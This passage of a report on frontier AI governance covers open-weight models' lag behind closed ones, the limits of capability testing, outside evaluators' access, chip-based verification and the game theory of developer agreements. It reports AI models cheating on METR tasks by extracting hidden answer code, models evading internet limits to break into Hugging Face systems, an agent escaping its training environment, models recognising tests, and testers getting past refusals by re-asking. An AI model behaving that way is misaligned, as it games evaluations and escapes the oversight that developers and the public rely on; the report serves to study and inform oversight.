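The 64 days for Kimi understate the usual wait, because the best open-weight score rises in jumps, when a new model is released. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score of 337 at the start of September 2026, and Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 323 in June, so people without access to closed models may have waited 148 days for a model as good as that one. If a new open-weight leader appears every three months and is three months behind when it appears, only closed models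 have a given capability for three to six months, or four and a half on average. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would lengthen the lag. If a company tests a model for two months before releasing it, an average capability stays within the original group for about six and a half months.

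Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking shrank from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven months by July 2026. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, still rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In spring 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and in July it could not tell whether open-weight models would follow. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. AISI warns against extending its July results to other abilities, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly help with biological weapons would spread.

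Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban some of them and fix weak safeguards, but with an open-weight model other people can remove the safeguards and share copies. AISI's testers had little need to remove safeguards from DeepSeek V4-Pro, because when it sometimes refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

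### What falling prices add

The price of using AI of a given capability is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked up the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year overall, with the rate slowing from 75-fold a year just after a model first reached the score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

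Suppose a criminal project would need $1 million worth of a new model's time. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the same work would cost $10,000 after about 22 months (ln 100 / ln 13 years). *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five- to ten-fold a year, in which case the drop would take between two and three years. Zhu, who adjusted the posted prices of thousands of models for quality, found that they fell by only about half each year, so the same drop would take more than six years. Zhu also found that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling.

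All these figures measure the cost of running a model, not training one, so they are weak evidence of how soon a new company could join the frontier. A low price alone also doesn't break the boundary, because a cheap closed model still comes with its developer's safeguards. Price matters most once the weights are public, when it determines how many people can afford to use them.

For hacking, that barrier is already low. A full attempt to hack one of AISI's simulated networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In a controlled test by Epoch, summarised by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The hardware is also accessible. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

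### Which boundary can hold, and against whom

The need for chips and capital can probably keep newcomers from the frontier for several years, since a rival would need tens of billions of dollars and a large supply of chips, most of which go to American data centres. The same barriers would delay a well-funded Chinese developer by a few months. They stop an individual who wants to misuse a model only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable one.

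A small number of companies decide whether to publish model weights, and once they publish, no one can enforce a boundary around the models. Washington debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). As of August, the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly did not cover open models either (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). An American ban alone would achieve little, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. On 3 December, the best American one was 84 days further behind the frontier, so removing every American open-weight model from the internet would not have set back the most advanced open weights.

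How much this matters depends on the catastrophe. If the danger is a developer losing control of a system more capable than any before it, the first company to run that risk will almost certainly be one of the present few, so a rule that covers those companies covers the right ones. If the danger is somebody using a model to attack a power grid, the present few control access to such a model for about half a year. AISI describes that interval as time for network defenders to prepare. Software companies can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software with the best closed models, but they also have to get the fixes to their users. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 worked out its attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users.

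## Can outsiders see what a developer's models can do?

Outsiders can see only part of what a developer's models can do. They can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they can seldom rule one out, and with unreleased models they depend on what the developer lets them examine. They can more easily check the developer's conduct, such as whether it runs the tests it promised to run.

### The river and the sluice

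In its later form, Ostrom's monitoring principle covers both the condition of the resource and the conduct of its users. In Valencia, that means monitoring the level of the river and what farmers do at the sluices. In frontier AI, the closest equivalent to the condition of the resource is what the models can do and how they tend to behave. Testers measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and alignment, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Monitoring the users means checking whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

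Fleischman and colleagues found that in large systems, monitoring the resource was most closely linked with success. This is a problem for AI, where the resource is harder to monitor than its users. Everyone who reads a river gauge sees the same level, but the result of a capability test depends on the testers' skill, time and access.

### How a capability test works

Testers give the model tasks with results they can check, such as breaking into a simulated company network. They supply software tools, let the model attempt each task several times and count the successes. In an alignment test, they put the model in a situation where it could cheat, lie or disobey, and record how often it does.

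METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, expresses its main result as a "time horizon". It estimates how long a skilled person would take to do each of a set of software tasks, then has a model attempt them. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the success rates. The time horizon is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

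When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
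|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of the others, but it based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

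The same month, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR would have had to write harder tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

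### Why a good result is weak evidence

A model may fail a test because the testers did not draw out its full ability. Drawing it out, which researchers call elicitation, includes finding good prompts, supplying the right tools and getting past refusals. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, which removed one reason for failure. But a clever user may still find a method the testers missed.

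Even with good elicitation, testers can easily miss rare successes. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task on 2 percent of its attempts. If testers let it try 20 times, they have a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing it succeed. If users make a thousand attempts after release, at least one will almost certainly work.

Testers are also short of time. METR chose its 38 tasks for Mythos 5 to get a quick answer. Such testing usually happens shortly before release, when the developer may already have been using the model internally for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example of what testing this late can miss. During internal testing at OpenAI, models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo, which tests models for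 deception, argues that no test of the finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Finally, research from 2025 and 2026 found that frontier models often recognise when they are being tested, and that this can change how they behave. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide their misbehaviour.

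All these problems make a test more likely to miss a danger than to report one that isn't there. A model that breaks into a simulated network can clearly do so, but a model that fails in one test may still be able to.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

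The US government had referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets by the time the companies confirmed the flaws.

The public learned of this major new capability because the two developers chose to report it. Nobody could have found it by testing their released models. The developers are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so the public cannot check whether they acted "promptly". Another developer could have found the same weaknesses and kept quiet, and outsiders might not know.

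Anthropic had been more open in the summer. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains how outsiders can check such claims. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, and checking it takes more expert attention.

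The companies had a good reason to be more secretive in December, because publishing the methods might have helped attackers before anyone could replace the cryptography. A fisheries inspector can publish a count of the fish without harming them, but the more dangerous an AI capability is, the stronger the case for telling few people about it. Full public monitoring may therefore be undesirable as well as difficult. A body with legal access and a duty of secrecy could at least confirm what a company had found and when.

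Outsiders often learn what a model can do from its developer's announcements. In September, for instance, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Do developers keep their promises?

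The most systematic study of compliance covers eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. Two researchers scored every company on each indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

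The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, had the six highest scores. A zero meant the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could keep a promise privately and still score zero on it. The study therefore measures disclosure better than compliance.

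Companies scored especially low on protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The lower figure must be right, because eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, three scored two points out of three, and the other two could have scored at most two points each. The total is therefore at most ten of 48 possible points, or 21 percent.

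The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

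| Company | White House commitments met, on public evidence to 2024 | Safety Index, July 2026 | Index grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | F |
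| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) | F |

The two sets of scores measure different things, so the lower grades in 2026 don't mean companies got worse. The index also depends partly on opinion, since the experts judged how good a company's practices were as well as whether it kept its commitments. Still, the same three companies scored highest in both.

A developer can also comply with a promise by weakening it first. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

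*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers disclose such changes. Zhu searched for every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the threshold that triggers a commitment or how binding the wording is. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

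Developers did not clearly explain what happened to the commitment in 64 percent of material changes. The figure falls to 30 percent if mentioning the commitment, or the type of commitment, counts as enough. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left 70 percent of the weakenings unclear, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. In nine cases, a developer replaced a file with a different text but kept the same web address or version label.

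One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed about a third of it row by row, and nobody else coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But anyone can repeat the coding, because the documents are public. Developers could also disclose their changes with little effort. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its main framework since version 2.2, while xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions. California requires large developers to justify a material change within 30 days, but as Zhu points out, a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it changed.

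These studies compare documents with other documents, so they don't show whether a company does what its framework promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks on this are still limited and there are no standardised external audits.

### Who the monitors are, and whom they answer to

| Monitor | Source of access | Who pays | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
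| Government institutes, such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI | Agreements with developers, or published weights | Taxpayers | Their governments |
| METR | Agreements with developers | Donors, including AISI | Its own leadership |
| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | A legal duty on large developers | The developer | The developer that hires them |
| Rival laboratories | Each other's public models, in 2025 | Their own company | Their own company |

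Rival developers know best what to look for in each other's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, while two other OpenAI models were easier to misuse. But Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the companies tested only models that were already public. Companies have obvious reasons to keep rivals away from their unreleased models.

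METR is the outside evaluator with the deepest access so far. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, though the companies give it a large amount of free use of their models. It can afford to be independent because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its weakness is that developers control its access to their models.

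The terms of that access improved during 2026. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information. METR said it had not changed any conclusions at OpenAI's request, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve the overall report, but they could remove confidential details or leave the project without an announcement. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

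In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, who have much the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what the first trials had achieved. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Later, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

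Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR researchers this access in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Their access is limited, but they may tell the public what the limits are.

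That right matters because readers otherwise can't tell how much an evaluator saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals. The public therefore has an independent opinion but can't check much of the evidence behind it.

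More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would bar evaluators from having other significant business with the companies or accepting payment that depends on their findings. The conditions would also give evaluators full editorial control. They would protect evaluators' judgement, but a company could still decline to invite an evaluator.

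The guards Ostrom described answered to the users of the commons, and Stern wanted monitors who answer to the public. AI evaluators don't formally answer to developers or the public, but they need the developers' permission to work. The nuclear industry's inspectors also depended on the companies they inspected, but they could go to a regulator with the power to close a plant. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body. The second step would help only if the government body had the power to act.

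### Checks between rival states

Neither the US nor the Chinese government would be reassured by a report from the other country's evaluators. Proposals for verification between the two countries mostly focus on chips, because chips are physical objects and a large training run needs thousands of them.

Yonadav Shavit set out the best-known scheme in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each AI chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched the declared runs. They could repeat short stretches of training to confirm that the records were genuine. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

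Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them to train a forbidden model. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one of the 10,000. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the secret run would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, which is long enough for several inspections. But if the 10,000 chips were smuggled and never declared, sampling the declared chips would not find them. With cooling, they would draw perhaps 14 megawatts, which is low enough to pass for a factory's power use.

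Other proposals rely on different evidence, and each has its own blind spot.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Very large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
| Tracking chip sales | Large stocks that a country has not declared | Chips smuggled or made in secret |
| Records stored on chips | Undeclared training on declared chips | Undeclared chips, and how dangerous a model is |
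| Inspectors inside laboratories | Missing tests and weak safeguards | Work that the developer has moved elsewhere |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Deliberate cheating | Dangers that the developer has not noticed |

Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators might one day check compliance with agreements to slow development, and they cite international nuclear safeguards as a precedent for on-site inspection. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they can measure uranium and theft reduces the stock, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors in an AI laboratory would also see research that the host country wants to keep from its rival, which gives both governments a reason to refuse.

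All these methods are better at finding large training runs than dangerous models. The two overlap less and less, since developers can now match a recent leading model with a small fraction of its training compute. A treaty that limited the size of training runs could therefore be fairly easy to verify and still fail to limit capability. Chinese developers partly make up for this by often publishing their weights, which lets foreign governments test the models as thoroughly as they like, but by then everyone else has access to them too.

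### What monitors could check now

A developer's conduct is easier to check than its models' capabilities, because many questions about conduct have definite answers. An evaluator with the right access can find out whether a company ran its promised tests before using a model internally, whether its monitoring covers all its AI agents, and who can copy the weights. In October, METR reported that three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring had exposed several new weaknesses, a finding that didn't require estimating the limits of a model's abilities.

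The most important promises in a safety framework apply only once a model reaches a dangerous capability, so an evaluator who can't measure that capability can't tell whether they apply yet. In autumn 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the removed evidence.

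Promises without such a condition avoid this problem. A developer could list every change to its framework and give evaluators access at all times, however capable its models are. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. That would meet the part of Ostrom's monitoring principle that covers conduct at any company that agreed to it, and legislators could require it of companies that didn't.

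An audit could show whether an AI company ran the tests it promised, but it would do less to establish how dangerous the company's models are. Like a chemical company that passed its Responsible Care audit and went on polluting, an AI company could run every promised test and miss a capability that none of them was designed to detect.

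## Will a few rivals keep an agreement on their own?

A few rivals can keep an agreement without anyone forcing them to if they expect to keep dealing with one another and none gains much by cheating. Frontier developers meet the first condition only partly and may not meet the second, because each hopes to win a contest that could end. By early December 2026, they were sharing some information about dangers, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for common limits, but the companies had not agreed on any.

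Bargaining is easier in a small group. Five developers form ten pairs, so their chief executives could all talk to one another in an afternoon, while the 84 irrigators who met in 1435 formed 3,486 pairs. A group of five can also more easily guess who broke a promise. But each member's cooperation matters more. If one of five leading developers breaks away, the other four may gain nothing by holding back, whereas thousands of farmers still have good reason to take turns when one of them steals water.

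### Promises and fines in the laboratory

In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested how much talk and penalties each contribute to cooperation. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

Students at Indiana University played in groups of eight, and each student received 25 tokens a round. A token earned 5 cents in a safe investment. Students could instead put tokens into a shared pool, which paid the group 23X − 0.25X² cents for a total of X tokens. Each student's share of that payment was proportional to the tokens they put in. The pool's profit over the safe investment was therefore 18X − 0.25X² cents, which peaks at 324 cents when the group invests 36 tokens and falls to zero at 72. Students who think only of their own earnings should invest eight tokens each, or 64 in total, for a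 group profit of 128 cents, just under 40 percent of the maximum.

In the basic version, the students could not talk and saw only the group's total. In other versions, they could discuss a joint plan, once or before every round. In some, they could also see what each numbered participant had invested and pay a fee to impose a larger fine on one of them.

| What the students could do | Pool's profit, % of maximum | After fees and fines | Decisions that broke the agreement |
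|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | – | – |
| Talk once | 55 | – | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73 | – | 13% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37 | 9 | – |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85 | 67 | 1% |
| Talk once, then vote against having fines | 56 | – | 42% |
| Talk once, then vote for having fines | 93 | 90 | 4% |

Communication alone more than doubled the students' profit, although nothing bound them to their promises and standard theory predicts no effect. Fines without communication left them worse off, because they spent more on fees and fines than they gained from using the pool somewhat better. Groups that talked and then chose to have fines did best and rarely needed to use them.

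That last result comes from only a handful of groups, and the ones that voted for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. When the experimenters imposed the fines, net profit was 67 percent, slightly less than groups achieved by talking before every round. Regular conversation may therefore work about as well as fines the group did not choose.

The temptation to cheat was also small. If everyone followed the best plan, each student would invest 4.5 tokens. A student who secretly invested 20 would have made 62 cents more that round, and the experimenters paid only half of that in cash. No student could win the whole game by cheating, whereas a frontier developer might hope to.

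### When cheating doesn't pay

A simple model shows how the size of the temptation to cheat affects whether rivals keep an agreement. Suppose several developers agree to hold back. In each round, a developer earns R if everyone keeps the agreement, T if it alone cheats, and P if everyone races, where T > R > P. The others notice cheating after k rounds, and from then on everyone races. Each developer weights the next round by δ relative to the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1.

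A developer that keeps the agreement forever earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A cheat earns T for k rounds and P ever after, which adds up to [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

R ≥ T − δᵏ(T − P), or δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left side, δᵏ, is the weight a developer gives today to the moment when the others catch it cheating. The right side is the gain from cheating, T − R, divided by the later loss, T − P. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 2/4. A developer whose rivals notice after one round will keep the agreement if δ is at least 0.5. If they take four rounds to notice, δ must be at least 0.84. If T is 20 instead of 5, δ must be at least 0.89 even when they notice after one round.

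Dasdan proves a version for rivals who may not notice cheating. If each round of cheating has a probability ψ of raising an alarm, cooperation lasts when (T − R)/(R − P) is at most ψδ/(1 − δ). With the first set of payoffs and a one-in-four chance of an alarm, δ must be at least 0.8. Every participant has to meet the condition, so cooperation is most likely to fail at the company with the most to gain from cheating or the least to look forward to. A developer about to run out of money may cheat even if the other four are patient.

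Dasdan's model has no false alarms, which is optimistic for AI, where test results are often open to dispute. If there were a 5 percent chance each year that developers wrongly concluded one of them had cheated, and everyone then went back to racing for good, the agreement would have a 40 percent chance of collapsing within ten years even if no one cheated. Because the punishment in this model is a return to the race, the developers would be enforcing their agreement by threatening to bring back the danger it was meant to reduce, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

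### A contest that might end

Farmers in Valencia could expect their grandchildren to share the same canal. AI developers may expect their contest to end, either in a decisive lead for one of them or in a catastrophe. Suppose a developer gives the next round a weight of d if the contest continues, and the contest has a chance q of ending first. Then δ = d(1 − q). The last column of the table assumes that d is 0.97 and that a developer expects nothing further once the contest ends.

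| Payoff from cheating alone (T) | Rounds before detection (k) | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Highest chance of ending per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 48% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.84 | 13% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 | 8% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.973 | None: the agreement fails anyway |

The possibility of a decisive lead makes an agreement harder to keep because it shortens the time over which developers expect to deal with each other. It also raises the payoff from cheating (T), since a developer that cheats might win before the others can respond.

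Catastrophe is different if racing causes it. Suppose a developer gains 20 by cheating, and the contest has a 15 percent chance of ending in each round whatever the developers do. Keeping the agreement is then worth about 17 and cheating about 25. Now suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent a round when anyone races but only 2 percent when all hold back. Cheating is still worth about 25, but keeping the agreement is worth about 61. So a developer has a strong reason to hold back if it believes that its own speed creates the danger and that it would lose everything in a catastrophe, but not if it thinks the danger is small or comes from its rivals.

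Price-fixing cartels face similar incentives, and there are enough of them to study. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that cartels last around five years on average, though many collapse almost at once and some survive for decades. Cartels had more trouble with new entrants, and with renegotiating the deal when conditions changed, than with secret cheating. AI developers would have to renegotiate constantly, because what counts as a dangerous model changes within months.

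Experts disagree about whether five years would be enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

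### What the developers have agreed so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that cause concern.

Members also compare methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), for example, describes how to simulate much of an attack. Testers have novices attempt the main steps of a mock biological weapons project, some with a model's help and some without, and measure how much more often those with help succeed. But each developer decides in its own safety framework which capabilities matter and what to do about them.

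Cooperation of this kind is easy to sustain because the payoff for defecting (T) is hardly larger than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R). A company that learns of a new way around its safeguards can fix them, and the company that warned it loses little. OpenAI and Anthropic also lost little by testing each other's public models in 2025. These exchanges build contacts and some trust, but we can't infer from them whether the companies would keep an agreement that made them fall behind their rivals.

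In its first safety framework, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

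The repeated game supports part of Anthropic's reasoning, though critics saw a broken promise. A promise to hold back regardless of what rivals do gives them no reason to hold back too. Cooperation lasts when each side makes its restraint depend on the others'. A specific offer to pause if named rivals did the same, with some way of checking, would therefore have been more useful than a much vaguer recommendation to the industry.

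### Two announcements on 30 November

The offers became more specific in the September essay, where Amodei proposed three steps: each company would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that parts of the second would be legally difficult and need government support, since an agreement among competitors to slow down can look like a cartel.

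On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with an outline for legislation and some voluntary steps. To slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also postponed the start of its next large training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

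Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want frontier developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

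This corresponds to the stage of the 1992 experiment when the students had started talking but had not agreed on a number of tokens or voted on fines. Talking helped a lot in the laboratory because the students settled on a definite plan and could see from the next round's total whether people were following it.

Both companies have held back to their own disadvantage. In September, after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter article *AI*. Investors did not seem to mind its restraint, but they may have judged the sacrifice small, and one morning's share price has many possible causes.

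The wait was short, at 14 days per model. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström called 14 days hopelessly inadequate (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He assumes, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic will release six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. Waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days, and waits of 90 days would add up to almost 18 months.

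Splitting a large concession into many small ones reduces both T and k. A developer that breaks a promise to wait a year might gain a year's lead before the others respond, but one that breaks a two-week promise gains two weeks at most if evaluators check each time. A series of short waits that every developer observed, and lengthened as trust grew, would therefore be more likely to last than a single long pause. So far only Anthropic has promised one.

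Amodei also argues that restraint need not be a sacrifice. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts better staff, and its rivals copy the practice to compete for them. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and Amodei reports that those companies nearly always take more interest in it after hearing this from a few candidates. If so, restraint sometimes benefits a company even without an agreement, at least when the practice is only a small burden. But Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy isn't worth this drawback, because Anthropic's racing induces others to race as well, and the safety standards it moves them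 towards are still far too low.

### A number to agree on

A limit needs a measure that all the companies accept. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week before Altman and Brockman's proposal. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. Roughly speaking, a model that gives the correct next fragment of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model might have 6. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would each promise not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

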